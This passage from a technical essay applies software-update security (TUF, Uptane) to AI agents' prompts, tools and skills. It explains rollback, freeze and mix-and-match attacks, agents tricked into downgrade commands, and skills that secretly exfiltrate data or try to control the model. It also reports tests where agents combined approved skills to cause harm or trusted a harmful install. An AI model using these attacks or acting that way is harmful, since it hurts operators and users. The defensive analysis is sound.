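Sometimes the newest release is faulty. Suppose the prompt team releases prompt 13 in snapshot 32, and within an hour the agent is refusing ordinary refunds. The company can't just put snapshot 31 back on the server, because every client that has received snapshot 32 will treat the older one as an attack. Uptane's *Exceptional operations* covers the case where a carmaker finds its latest updates less reliable than the previous ones and needs to go back. But by default, Uptane rejects any metadata with a lower version number.

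The solution is to publish the old content under a new version number. The prompt team releases the text of prompt 12 again as prompt 14, and the company lists the new metadata in snapshot 33. The text and its digest are unchanged, but every version number is higher, so clients install it like any other update. Clients that have received snapshot 33 won't go back to prompt 13, because it is now an old version too. An attacker can't use the same method without the prompt team's key.

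A manufacturer asked on the forum of Toradex, a maker of small computers for industrial products, how its customers could return to older software without a network connection (*Ability to Downgrade with Offline Updates*). The reply was to give them a freshly downloaded "Lockbox", Toradex's bundle for offline updates, containing the old version, which the device would then install as an update. The manufacturer objected that its customers could not go back by themselves while they waited for the new bundle.

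That delay is the method's main drawback. A company that keeps its prompt team's keys offline must still be able to get to the keys quickly in an emergency, or its agents will go on using the faulty prompt while someone fetches them.

The publisher must also keep track of the version numbers it has issued. In another Toradex thread, *Failed to update Director metadata*, devices had rejected legitimate updates as rollbacks. The reply suggests that someone had set up used devices again as new ones, so their stored version numbers were higher than those they now received. A company that rebuilt its publishing server from an old backup could cause the same failure in all its agents at once. Before releasing anything, it would have to raise its version numbers above the last ones clients had received.

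### Manual downgrades

Some operators may want a quicker way to return to an older version, such as a command that makes the client accept it. But the client can't distinguish an operator from an attacker who has gained access to the command, so the publisher's keys no longer determine which versions the client accepts.

Apertis, a Linux distribution for electronic devices, warns that attackers can misuse rollbacks in this way. It allows a system to return to the previous version only during an upgrade, for example if the new version fails to start. Once a version has started successfully, the system should never go back to an earlier one.

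An agent could follow the same rule by keeping prompt 12 until prompt 13 had passed a short test. The test would catch a prompt that refers to a missing tool or makes the agent fail immediately. It would catch few of the faults that matter most, because an agent with a bad refund rule starts normally and may work for days before anyone notices, and by then the operator would need a new release to fix it.

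If the client does accept manual downgrades, the damage depends on how the downgrade changes its trusted state. If the client loads prompt 12 but keeps its record that prompt 13 exists, it still refuses old versions of every other file and will recognize prompt 14 as an update. But if the command deletes or lowers the stored version numbers, the client loses rollback protection for every file in the repository, including skills that nobody meant to downgrade.

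This is a particular concern for agents that can run commands and edit files. An attacker might trick such an agent into using the downgrade command or deleting the stored metadata, so operators should keep both out of reach of the agent's tools.

A publisher can also offer older versions without weakening the checks. The current metadata for a Python library may list several releases. In Kuppusamy and colleagues' example, versions 1.7 and 1.8 of Django, a web framework, are both available. A user who needs version 1.7 can choose it from the latest list, so the metadata itself doesn't have to return to an earlier version. The publisher decides which old releases stay on the list and can remove one when someone finds a serious fault in it. Clients will accept the faulty release as approved until the publisher removes it.

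## Freeze: hiding that a newer version exists

Rollback checks look for a decrease in version numbers, so they miss a freeze attack, in which no number decreases. The client in the example trusts timestamp 412, which lists snapshot 31. Suppose the company finds a fault in its refund skill and releases a repaired version 5 in snapshot 32. When the client next requests the timestamp file, an attacker who controls the mirror sends number 412 again. The signature is valid and the number matches the stored one, so the client treats its files as up to date, as they would be on most days.

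The attacker only needs a copy of the last response to replay, not keys or an archive of old releases. To detect the replay, the client has to know how recent a response should be.

### Timestamps and expiry dates

TUF puts an expiry date in every metadata file. A server keeps signing new timestamp files even when nothing has changed, so a client should always be able to get an unexpired one. If it can't, something is wrong, but the client can't tell what.

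The client records the time when an update begins and checks expiry dates against that time, so a file that was valid at the start can't expire during a slow download and make the update fail. If the newest root metadata, the timestamp, the snapshot or the targets metadata has expired, the client abandons the update and reports a possible freeze attack. It ignores expiry dates on older root files.

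A client that follows the steps in The Update Framework's specification literally can miss a freeze attack. When a timestamp file has the same version number as the stored one, the client discards it and stops before the expiry check, so it could receive timestamp 412 every day for a year without reporting an error. But the specification forbids clients to trust an expired file, so the client also has to check the expiry date of its stored timestamp.

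Python's *PEP 458*, the plan for using TUF on PyPI, recommends that the timestamp and snapshot expire after one day and the root and targets metadata, which rarely change, after one year. One day allows for mirrors that synchronize daily and computers whose clocks are badly wrong. In June, Thomson Reuters (2026) published a schedule for its TUF repository that set the timestamp to expire after seven days and the root and targets metadata after about a year.

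The expiry dates on the other files matter if someone steals the timestamp key. The thief can sign a new timestamp every day that lists snapshot 31, and the freeze then lasts until snapshot 31 expires. The snapshot's expiry date limits the freeze only if a different key signs the snapshot. In a discussion of *PEP 458*, developers proposed a single online key for all of PyPI's metadata except root. They pointed out that short expiry dates on the package listings would then add no protection, because whoever stole that key could re-sign the listings too.

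### How long a release can stay hidden

Suppose the company's server signs a new timestamp every six hours, and each is valid for 24 hours. It signs timestamp 412 at 6:00 on Tuesday, and the company releases the repaired refund skill at 9:00. The attacker can keep sending timestamp 412 until 6:00 on Wednesday, which hides the repair for 21 hours. If timestamps were valid for 30 days, the repair would stay hidden for 29 days and 21 hours.

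If each timestamp is valid for a period *T* and the server signs one every *i* hours, the last timestamp without the new release is at most *i* hours old when the release comes out. The attacker can keep using it for between *T* − *i* and *T* after that.

| Each timestamp is valid for | Server signs every | A release can stay hidden for |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 to 24 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 to 7 days |
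| 30 days | 1 day | 29 to 30 days |

The client's update schedule adds to these times. If it checks once a day, it may detect the expired timestamp almost a day late. A client that doesn't check until its stored timestamp expires will miss any releases in that period, even without an attacker. An agent that loaded the old skill on Monday will also still have the text in its context on Wednesday if the session is still running. Refusing the next update doesn't remove that text, so the operator of a long-running agent also needs a way to end the session or reload its files.

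### What short expiry costs

The last column of the table also shows how long the signing server can be down before honest clients start refusing its metadata. Every extra hour allowed for repairs lets an attacker hide a new version for an hour longer. With 24-hour timestamps, a server that breaks down on Friday evening sets off freeze warnings on every client by Saturday evening. The clients can't distinguish this from an attack, and operators who have seen several false alarms may well turn off the check. Thomson Reuters's schedule avoids most of this trouble by starting to re-sign the timestamp six days before it expires, but it allows a freeze to last a week.

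An agent on an isolated network gets new metadata only when somebody carries it in. A 24-hour expiry would require a delivery every day, so the operator will probably want a longer expiry and has to accept longer exposure to freeze attacks.

Expiry dates also depend on the client's clock. A fast clock makes the client reject good files, while a slow one makes it accept expired files, which is more dangerous because nothing appears to be wrong. *RFC-0134* (2021), a design document for Google's Fuchsia operating system, describes devices that report the approximate build date of their software, which could be a few months old, until they get the correct time. The system's update checks did not wait for the correct time, and the developers decided that updates should not depend on it. With such a clock, a client of The Update Framework (TUF) would accept any timestamp that had expired since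 the build date, so a freeze could last for months. TUF lists a special mode for devices with wrong clocks as an open question. Where a trusted time source exists, it is safer to follow Uptane, which requires a car's computers to get a fairly recent time whenever they start.

### Withheld root metadata

New root metadata is harder to protect from a freeze than a new prompt. Suppose someone steals the company's timestamp and snapshot keys. The company replaces both keys and lists the new ones in root version 4. The thief, who also controls a mirror, withholds root 4 from the client. The client still treats version 3 as the newest, and version 3 lists the stolen keys, so the thief can keep signing timestamps and snapshots that the client accepts.

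This ends only when root 3 or the targets metadata expires, which could take almost a year under the expiry periods that PEP 458 recommends. Making the root metadata expire sooner would help, but the company would have to fetch its offline root keys more often.

Replacing the timestamp key every time the company publishes new root metadata also helps. A client stuck on root 3 then can't verify any timestamp signed with the new key, and the last one signed with the old key soon expires. An attacker without the old key can hide root 4 for only a day or so. This doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen the old key, which is the case where the company most needs its clients to get root 4.

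### Withdrawn files

Publishers sometimes need to withdraw a file. If the company discovers that its refund skill leaks customers' addresses, it can remove the skill from the targets metadata. But clients learn of a removal the same way they learn of any other change, so a frozen client continues to treat the skill as approved. Advice to revoke bad skills, such as that of the security nonprofit OWASP, works only if clients learn of the revocation.

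A registry could instead publish a separate list of withdrawn skills. An attacker can freeze this list too, by sending last week's copy, which is genuine and doesn't mention the skill withdrawn yesterday. The attacker could also block the list, which leaves the client unprotected if it loads skills without it. To work under attack, the list needs an expiry date, and the client must stop loading skills from that registry once its copy has expired.

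TUF treats a file as approved only while recent metadata lists it, so the approval eventually lapses if the publisher stops issuing metadata. A client that saves an approval once and never renews it can't learn that the approval was withdrawn. An MCP client that reuses a cached tool list for as long as the server permits has the same problem until the cache expires.

### Public logs

Another approach is to record every release in a public log that nobody can secretly edit. Google runs one, the checksum database, for its programming language, Go. It holds the digest of each published version of each public Go library. When a project uses a version for the first time, Go's tools look up its digest in the log and reject the download if it doesn't match. Each signed summary of the log covers all earlier entries, and the tools check that every new summary is consistent with the last one they stored.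 Changing or deleting an old entry would therefore leave evidence.

The log makes it hard to give one victim a doctored copy of a version that everyone else gets intact. An author can also monitor it for releases they never made, which a signature check alone wouldn't reveal if someone had stolen the author's key.

But the log keeps old versions as well as new ones, so the proof that version 1.3 of a library is in the log stays valid after version 1.4 appears. Go's tools get the list of available versions from another source, usually a proxy server, and if that source leaves out version 1.4, every digest the client checks will still match. The signed summary has no date, so a client can't tell from it alone whether it describes today's log or last month's. To detect a freeze, the client would need a recent, dated statement of where the log ends. TUF's timestamp file provides the equivalent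 for a repository.

*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) links the entries of a release log so that even a very outdated client can efficiently verify new releases and changes of signing keys. Independent servers sign each release before it enters the log, and clients accept only releases signed this way. In a test on PyPI data, a client got security comparable to verifying every update itself while using one-fifth of the bandwidth.

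### Pins and waiting periods

A user who pins a file chooses to freeze it at one version, which blocks both malicious updates (rug pulls) and fixes. Programmers, whose projects may depend on hundreds of packages written by strangers, have long disagreed about whether this is a good tradeoff.

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites a survey in which security experts and developers ranked pinning among the three best safeguards for its cost. It also cites one in which most developers who used npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, preferred to let versions float, which means installing the newest version within a permitted range. Supporters of pinning argue that a malicious update can do harm as soon as it is installed, whereas many known vulnerabilities are hard to exploit. Supporters of floating reply that people forget to update their pins and can go years without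 receiving an available fix.

As a compromise, the client can install new versions automatically, but only after they have been public for some time, in the hope that somebody will discover a malicious one first. According to Datadog Security Labs, waiting one week, or even one day, would have blocked the malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. The idea is older than its use in security. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) notes that Depfu, an update service, introduced a delay in 2019 mainly to send developers fewer update requests.

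Waiting periods then spread quickly. Willison lists seven package tools that added or extended one between September 2025 and February 2026. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. This protects users who pin a version number without a digest, because someone with a stolen publishing token can no longer add a malicious file to an old, trusted release.

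*Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how a pinned version defeated a waiting period. Nx, a JavaScript build tool, had set a seven-day wait before installing new releases, but it had also pinned a version of its package manager, pnpm, that predated the setting. In May 2026, pnpm ignored the setting on a contributor's machine and installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. Credentials stolen from that machine contributed to a malicious release of an Nx extension a week later. Older versions of Rust's package manager also ignore the waiting period, but they print a warning (ekse, 2026, *Dependency cooldowns in rust*). The newest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error when a setting is unsupported, which is better behavior for a security control and what a skill loader should do too.

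*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting depends on other people not waiting. It argues that the registry should instead hold back each new release for everyone, as Debian does, while scanners and volunteers examine it. The objection is weaker where security companies scan new packages automatically, since they can find malware before it harms anyone. It may be stronger for skills, where the harmful change could be one plausible sentence in a text file.

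Waiting also delays urgent fixes. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, reports that Dependabot and two other tools now let users end the wait early when someone publishes a relevant security advisory. That exception works only if the client receives the advisory, so an attacker able to freeze the client's information can keep the faulty version in place for the full wait.

### A test of pinning

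He et al. measured how pinning helps and harms a project. They took 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm, and simulated which versions each would have installed on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They then repeated the simulation with every direct dependency (a package the project itself names) pinned. Most of a project's packages are indirect dependencies, which its direct dependencies bring in. The typical GitHub repository in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones.

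| Average per project | Developers' own settings | All direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies, direct and indirect | 432 | 428 |
| Automatic updates since the first date | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Packages present in several versions | 22.4 | 23.5 |

Pinning hardly reduced the number of places where a malicious update could enter, but left projects with about a quarter more vulnerable dependencies. In the researchers' fitted model, pinning removes nearly a quarter of the floating dependencies in a project with 20 dependencies and about an eighth in a project with 100, but increases their number in projects with more than 498. The number can rise because npm installs both versions of a package when a project pins one and another dependency requires the other, and the extra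 copy may bring in more floating dependencies of its own.

The study probably overstates the downsides of pinning, because the simulated developers never updated their pins. It also counts possible entry points for malicious updates, not actual attacks. npm is also unusual in installing several versions of a package.

He and colleagues recommend that application developers use a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, rather than let every version float. They also simulated a shared defense in which the maintainers of 100 carefully chosen packages pin their dependencies and review every update. This cut the average spread of a malicious update by 30%, or by 76% if npm let those packages pass all their pins on to their users. Both figures assume that the reviewers work instantly and miss nothing.

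For agents, He and colleagues' main finding is a reason to avoid partial pins. It applies to a pinned skill whose script installs unpinned packages when it runs, but not to a digest of a whole skill folder, which works like a lock file for everything in the folder. The drawbacks of staying on old versions apply in both cases.

Much of the dispute goes away if the client checks for new versions and installs them in separate steps. In TUF, the framework reports an update and the application decides whether to download it. An operator can therefore pin refund skill 4 and still fetch new metadata every few hours. The client can alert someone to review the pin when version 5 appears or version 4 disappears from the list, and it can also report when metadata stops arriving. The pin then blocks only installation, and a person who knows which versions are available decides when to change it.

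### Skills that go out of date on their own

Even without an attacker, the instructions in a skill can become wrong when the software they describe changes. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, using 57 public code repositories, mostly for AI software, and 105 of their official releases. For each release, language models wrote two drafts of a set of skills for the previous version, and an expert corrected the better draft. The researchers then marked every line that the release had made wrong, such as one that used a removed command or gave an old default.

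Each set contained outdated lines, with a median of 92 and a maximum of 375. An agent could still load the skills, and nothing in them indicated that the old commands were outdated.

The researchers gave six AI models the old skills and the full list of code changes, and asked them to update the skills. They scored each model using F1, which combines the share of outdated lines that the model changed or removed with the share of its edits that were to outdated lines, and has a maximum of 100%.

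Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 69.7%, and MiniMax-M2.5 came last with 29.9%. GPT-5.4 caught the most outdated lines, about three-quarters, but 44% of the lines it changed were not on the researchers' list. The weaker models mostly missed files that needed changes. When the researchers told the models which files to edit in the 20 hardest cases, the average score rose only from 32.8% to 45.0%. Newer models may do better, but an operator would have had to review the work of any of these six.

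The study doesn't show how common the problem is, because Duan and colleagues chose releases that they knew had made skills outdated. They also didn't measure how much worse agents work with the old text. But they did find that skills matched to the right version raised the quality of GPT-5.4's work on ten repositories from 5.9 to 8.7 points out of 10, so agents with outdated skills could miss a large improvement. Wang and colleagues measured the harm more directly in sandbox tests, where agents with old skill text skipped a required step more often.

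Expiry dates and timestamps can't detect this kind of staleness, because they show that a skill is the newest version its publisher has released, and the publisher may not have updated it since the software changed. Pinning the skill while the software keeps updating makes the skill more out of date. The operator would have to record which release of the software each skill was written for, and review the skill whenever that software changes.

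## Mix-and-match: files from different releases

The Update Framework (TUF) defines a mix-and-match attack as getting a client to accept metadata files that "never existed together on the repository at the same time". The definition depends only on the repository's history, not on whether the files work together or do any harm. A client can therefore check for this attack using signed records, without understanding what is in a prompt or a tool definition.

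Samuel and colleagues note that this problem affects package managers more than programs that update a single application, because an application's repository often holds only a few files. An agent is more like a package manager's client, because different people write its parts and each part changes on its own schedule.

### Why separate checks miss it

In the running example, the company has released 12 prompts, 7 tool manifests and 4 refund skills, which makes 336 possible combinations. A client that checked only signatures would accept all of them. But going from the first version of every file to the latest takes only 20 version increases, so at most 21 of these combinations were ever current.

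Checking each file separately for rollback and expiry doesn't detect a mix-and-match attack. Suppose a client has prompt 11 and manifest 6, and the company replaces both at once. An attacker delivers the new prompt but withholds the new manifest. Neither file is older than the client's copy, so both pass the rollback check. The metadata for manifest 6 may also be months from expiring. To detect the attack, the client needs a signed statement that covers the whole set of files.

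### From the timestamp to the files

TUF uses a snapshot to define which files belong to a release. The timestamp fixes one snapshot, the snapshot fixes the version of each targets metadata file, and those files fix the digest of each prompt, manifest and skill. Once the client has verified the timestamp, a mirror can fail to deliver files but can't change which ones make up the release.

The client compares the snapshot's digest with the one in the timestamp before it checks the snapshot's signature. This order is safe because the client has already verified the timestamp, and it lets the client reject a wrong file quickly.

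Each targets metadata file must have the exact version listed in the snapshot, so newer and older files both fail the check. The snapshot may omit the files' digests, but then the repository must guarantee that the version number alone identifies each file unambiguously.

### Reading one release while the next is being written

Such strict checks can block legitimate updates on a busy repository. Suppose a client has just downloaded snapshot 31 when the company publishes snapshot 32 with prompt 13. If the server overwrote its old files, the client would request the prompt metadata, receive version 13 instead of the version 12 listed in snapshot 31, and abandon the update. In a registry where authors publish all day, this could happen often enough to amount to a denial of service.

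TUF's solution is called consistent snapshots. The server keeps the old files and gives the new ones different names. Each metadata file's name starts with its version number, as in `31.snapshot.json`, and the name of each prompt, manifest or skill starts with its digest. The client works out these names from metadata it has already verified, so it can finish reading the old release while the server writes the new one.

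The timestamp file keeps a plain name because the client can't know its version number in advance. The metadata also refers to other files by their plain names, without the prefixes, so a role with offline keys doesn't have to re-sign its metadata every time one of those files gets a new version.

The server needs enough storage to keep replaced files until slow clients have finished with them. That is trivial for prompts and skills, but not for model weights.

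### Prompt 12 with tool manifest 6

Suppose prompt 11 contained an instruction not to spend more than $100 without approval, while the payment tool in manifest 6 accepted any amount. In the next release, the company moved the limit into the tool's input schema in manifest 7, and the software that runs the tool rejects anything higher. The prompt team then removed the instruction from prompt 12 because it seemed redundant.

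Snapshot 30 lists prompt 11 and manifest 6, and snapshot 31 lists prompt 12 and manifest 7. Both releases limit spending, but an agent that loads prompt 12 with manifest 6 has no spending limit.

An attacker who controls a mirror tries to give this pair to a client that still trusts snapshot 30. The attacker passes on the genuine timestamp, snapshot 31 and prompt 12, but replaces the new manifest and its metadata with manifest 6 and its original metadata.

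| Check | Prompt 12 | Manifest 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the version at least as high as the client's own? | Yes, 12 against 11 | Yes, 6 against 6 |
| Is the metadata unexpired? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this the version listed in snapshot 31? | Yes | No, the snapshot lists 7 |

The last check refuses the pair. The client discards the old manifest metadata and reports that it can't find a valid manifest.

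### Parts from several publishers

Now suppose the payment tool belongs to an outside company with its own TUF repository. No snapshot lists both the prompt and the manifest, so TUF leaves it to the application to check whether the two are compatible.

If the payment company releases manifest 7 a day late, a client will find that both repositories are consistent and up to date, and will load prompt 12 with manifest 6. This isn't an attack, and TUF's definition of mix-and-match doesn't cover it because the two files were never meant to be on one repository. An attacker could cause the same mismatch by freezing only the payment company's repository, but only until its timestamp expired.

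The agent's company could prevent this by testing the outside manifest with its own prompt and then publishing a copy in its own repository. A single snapshot would then cover both files. But every fix from the payment company would have to wait until the agent's company had tested and copied it.

Publishers can also state the requirement in the metadata. TUF lets them attach custom information to each file, such as its dependencies, so the entry for prompt 12 could require manifest 7 or later. TUF delivers this information without interpreting it, so the loader would have to read it and refuse to start the agent if the requirement wasn't met.

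### Uptane's two repositories

Carmakers have the same problem on a larger scale. A car contains more than a hundred small computers, according to *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019), a survey of wireless car updates. Many suppliers write the software for these computers, but the carmaker decides which versions go into which car. *ScalOTA* (Shoker, Alves and Esteves-Verissimo, 2023) points out that TUF was not designed for this arrangement. Uptane, the variant of TUF for cars, handles it with two repositories. It is the published design closest to what an agent with several publishers needs.

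The Image repository holds the software and signed metadata about each file. The people who manage it update it fairly rarely, and suppliers can sign their own software through delegated roles. The Director repository is an automated service that chooses the set of files for each car.

To get an update, the car's main computer sends the Director a signed report of the software installed on each computer in the car. The Director checks the report against its own database and chooses a set of updates. Uptane requires it to consider dependencies and conflicts between the files, but leaves the method to the carmaker. The Director then signs a list of which computers in that car should install which files. The main computer accepts a file only if the Director's metadata and the Image repository's metadata agree on its name, length and digests.

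The Director signs lists on demand, so its keys have to be online. A thief with only these keys couldn't get malicious software past a computer that checks both repositories, because the Image repository wouldn't list it. But the Image repository approves each file individually, so the thief could still choose genuine files that don't work together.

To limit that choice, Uptane recommends that both repositories give each file a release counter, which rises with every new version, and a list of compatible hardware. The metadata for an agent's prompt could similarly name the model weights the prompt was written for.

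The Uptane standard defines a mix-and-match attack differently, as installing a set of updates that don't interoperate properly, even if each one is valid. A client can't detect this from the repository's history alone, so the Director needs dependency information to determine which versions work together.

### Mixed bundles

Shoker and colleagues complained that nobody had publicly and rigorously formalized Uptane's protocols. Researchers have since done much of this work. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) lists several studies, including Ioana Boureanu's symbolic proof of Uptane 2.0.

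Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) carried out the broadest analysis, in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*. They first used the program Tamarin to work out whether an attacker could forge messages on each connection or only replay old ones. They then tested eight rules against nine kinds of attacker using a model checker, which searches a model of the protocol for any sequence of steps that breaks a given rule. The search finished in 69 of the 72 cases. It found five known attacks and six new vulnerabilities.

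One rule was that a computer must never accept metadata that specifies an incompatible set of files to install. Another was that the files installed in the car must always be compatible. The model checker proved that the first rule held against an attacker who controlled the car's internal network but had stolen no keys. It found that the same attacker could break the second rule, in what Lorch and colleagues call a mixed-bundles attack. An attacker who could interfere only with connections outside the car couldn't carry out this attack.

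The paper doesn't describe the steps of this attack, but Uptane's standard lists a similar one, in which the attacker lets a valid set of updates start installing and then blocks some of them. This attacker can drop messages inside the car, which is probably enough to block an update. If one computer gets its update and another doesn't, the car ends up with a mix of old and new software, even though every instruction it received was correct.

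The same thing could happen to an agent. TUF makes each file available to the application as soon as that file passes its checks. If the loader installs prompt 12 immediately and manifest 7 then fails to download, the agent is left with prompt 12 and manifest 6. A loader should therefore put all the new files in a separate folder, verify the complete set and switch to it in one step.

Running sessions also need protection, because an agent reads the body of a skill only when a task calls for it. If the loader replaces the files during a session, an agent that started with prompt 12 may open a skill written for prompt 13. Keeping the old folder until the session ends prevents this, just as consistent snapshots protect a download. Pinning can also create a mixture if an operator pins one skill and lets everything else update, so pinning a whole release is safer.

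### Criticisms of Uptane's rollback protection

The 2019 survey says Uptane is vulnerable to rollback, citing *ASSURED* and *Mercury*. *Mercury* is weak support for a claim about cars because it deals with community repositories such as PyPI. It also shares two authors with the original Uptane paper.

*ASSURED* (2018), a design for updating small devices, describes Uptane's partial verification. Some of a car's computers are too weak to check all the metadata, so Uptane lets them check only the Director's list of files. They can also skip the comparison with the snapshot, because they may not have one. Uptane's *best practices* allow such a computer to check more metadata if it has enough processing power.

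Lorch and colleagues focused on these weaker computers and found two ways to roll them back. In the first, the attacker controls the car's internal network and has stolen the Director's signing keys. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker would also need the Image repository's keys, which should be kept offline. But those keys don't protect a computer that never checks the Image repository's metadata. The same attacker could also install malicious software on it directly, which is worse than a rollback.

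The second rollback needs no stolen keys, but works only if the carmaker leaves out two safeguards that Uptane recommends but doesn't require: raising the version number whenever metadata changes, and giving each file a release counter. Without them, the computer can't tell which of two genuine files is newer. The attacker must also keep the computer from learning the current time, so that the old metadata doesn't appear to have expired. Lorch and colleagues acknowledge that a carmaker might omit the numbers deliberately, so that a computer could switch back and forth between two equivalent versions.

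They reported their findings to Uptane's standards body, which accepted them as legitimate. The table shows the response described in the 2024 paper.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the Director an old report of the car's software | Control of the connection to the Director | Fixed in Uptane 2.1 |
| Freeze | Control of connections outside the car | Issue open |
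| Mixed bundles | Control of the car's internal network | No specific fix named |
| Rollback where the carmaker omits both safeguards | Control of the network, but no stolen keys | No specific fix named |
| Rollback despite the safeguards | Control of the car's internal network and the Director's signing keys | No specific fix named |

The researchers said further changes to the standard were in progress. They analyzed the written design rather than a working system because they knew of no complete, freely available implementation. A carmaker's own protections may therefore prevent some of these attacks, and careless implementation may introduce other problems.

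The first attack in the table would matter to any service that chooses files based on what an agent reports having installed. If an attacker can replay last month's report, the service will choose updates for a configuration the agent no longer has. Each report therefore needs proof that it is recent.

### A Director for agents

The agent formats and signing schemes described so far have no counterpart to the Director. The Model Context Protocol covers the tools that a server offers, while the Agent Skills format and NVIDIA's signature each cover one folder. None identifies a set of prompts, tools and skills from different publishers that someone has approved for use together.

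A company could build such a system on Uptane's model. Each publisher would sign its own files, and the company's Director would sign a list for each agent, naming versions that the company had tested together. The Director would need a record of those tests and a secure online key, so the system would take considerably more work to run than a single TUF repository. But an ordinary server or laptop can easily check a few signed text files, so the agent's loader could verify both repositories in full and avoid the weaknesses of partial verification.

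## Approved parts that do harm together

Suppose the company in the example adds two skills to its next release. One looks up customer records, and the other sends email to suppliers. A reviewer checks each skill and finds it suitable for its job. Both are current, validly signed and in the same snapshot, but the agent can now email customer records to people outside the company, which nobody approved.

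This harmful combination isn't a mix-and-match attack, because the company released these files together. Snapshot checks can't detect it, since a snapshot records which files belong together but not what they do. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives a similar example: a file reader and a web client each pass security checks but together can leak an internal document.

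### Inherited permissions

In ordinary software, a programmer usually decides in advance which component passes data to which, but an agent makes many of these decisions during the task. All the text it has loaded shares one context, so a customer record that one skill retrieved is still there when the agent follows the next skill's instructions.

Skills also inherit the session's permissions. According to Li and colleagues, a user approves a skill once, and it can then read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. A skill's author can declare what it needs, but the format's specification doesn't require anyone to enforce the declaration. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, skills run with the operator's privileges and without a sandbox (an isolated environment), according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). A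 skill that only needs to read a calendar can therefore access whatever the operator can.

Some programs restrict skills more than others. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on the Claude API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, although Claude Code now offers isolation modes too. *After the Party* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's skill registry, ClawHub, points out that identical skill text can have different capabilities in different deployments. A registry's approval therefore doesn't determine what a skill can do on a particular machine.

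An agent's set of skills may also change without a person choosing the change. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets agents find and add more skills by themselves. The available scanners assess each new skill, but not the agent with that skill added.

### Chains inside one skill

Capabilities can combine harmfully even within a single skill. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) scanned 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry. It compared what each skill's metadata declared with what its code and instructions did, using a list of 29 capabilities. It used conventional program analysis for the code and a language model for the text.

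The study found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of the skills. Of the mismatches it classified by cause, 81.1% looked like developers' oversights and 18.9% like malice. About 5.0% of the skills (2,490) appeared to contain a multi-step attack, most often one that stole secrets and sent them out.

Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks that ran the study, explains in its summary, *Trust No Skill*, why simpler scanners miss such attacks. A scanner that checks one capability at a time detects an ordinary file read and an ordinary network connection, and flags neither. The figures partly support this explanation. Only 10% of undeclared file operations looked malicious, compared with 58% of undeclared chains that collected data and sent it out. But 56% of undeclared credential uses looked malicious without any chain, as did 96% of undeclared instructions meant to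 control the model.

All these results are predictions, because the researchers didn't run the skills. Their analysis also ignores where data goes, so a skill that contacts its own service looks the same as one that sends data to an attacker. A careful reviewer could find these chains by reading one skill from start to finish, but that wouldn't reveal a chain that spans two skills by different, honest authors.

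### Pairs of approved skills

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked 1,520 skills from ClawHub for pairs that could do harm together. They labelled each skill with up to eight capabilities and defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data out. More than half of the skills matched a forbidden combination on their own. Among the other 651 skills, 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs matched one.

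Most of the matches were false alarms, partly because the labels came from text patterns that a passing mention of a network could trigger. Two language models and then a person examined a sample of 200 matches, from which the researchers estimated that 18% of all matches were real risks, with a margin of error from 11% to 27%. If a pair's matches tend to be real or false together, about 4% of the pairs, or roughly 8,600, would be risky. The estimate depends on the judgment of one person, who had already seen the models' answers. But even a much lower figure would leave thousands of risky pairs that can't be found by checking skills one at a time.

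*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act on such combinations, using simulated environments in which one skill's output could lead the agent to do harm in a later step.

| What the earlier step supplies | Models tested | Harmful outcomes without it | Harmful outcomes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target that another skill can act on | 9 | 1.4% | 33.6% |
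| A favorable security review before an installation | 5 | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| Advice that the agent may mistake for approval | 10 | 15.7% | 34.0% |

The contrast in the first row comes partly from the test's design. A trial counted as harmful only if one skill found a target and the other acted on the same target, so a single skill could hardly ever produce a harmful trial. In the installation test, the software offered was itself harmful, so the result shows misplaced trust more than harmless parts combining. In the approval test, related background information raised the rate to 27.0% without advice from another skill.

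Results varied widely between models in the first test, which used neutrally worded tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed the harmful combination, while DeepSeek-V4 did so in 91.5% of trials. The rate was 4.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.1% for its successor, GPT-5.5. A company that upgraded its model could therefore make an approved pair of skills much more dangerous without changing either skill.

In a control run by Wang, Qian and colleagues, loading a risky pair of skills didn't make models more willing to comply with a harmful request. Six models given the same request complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with a risky pair. The request named the harmful action outright, and the models only had to answer in text, whereas the agent in Xie and colleagues' first test needed both skills to do the harm. The two results are compatible if skills determine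 what an agent can do, while its willingness depends mostly on the model and the request.

### Updates that break earlier behavior

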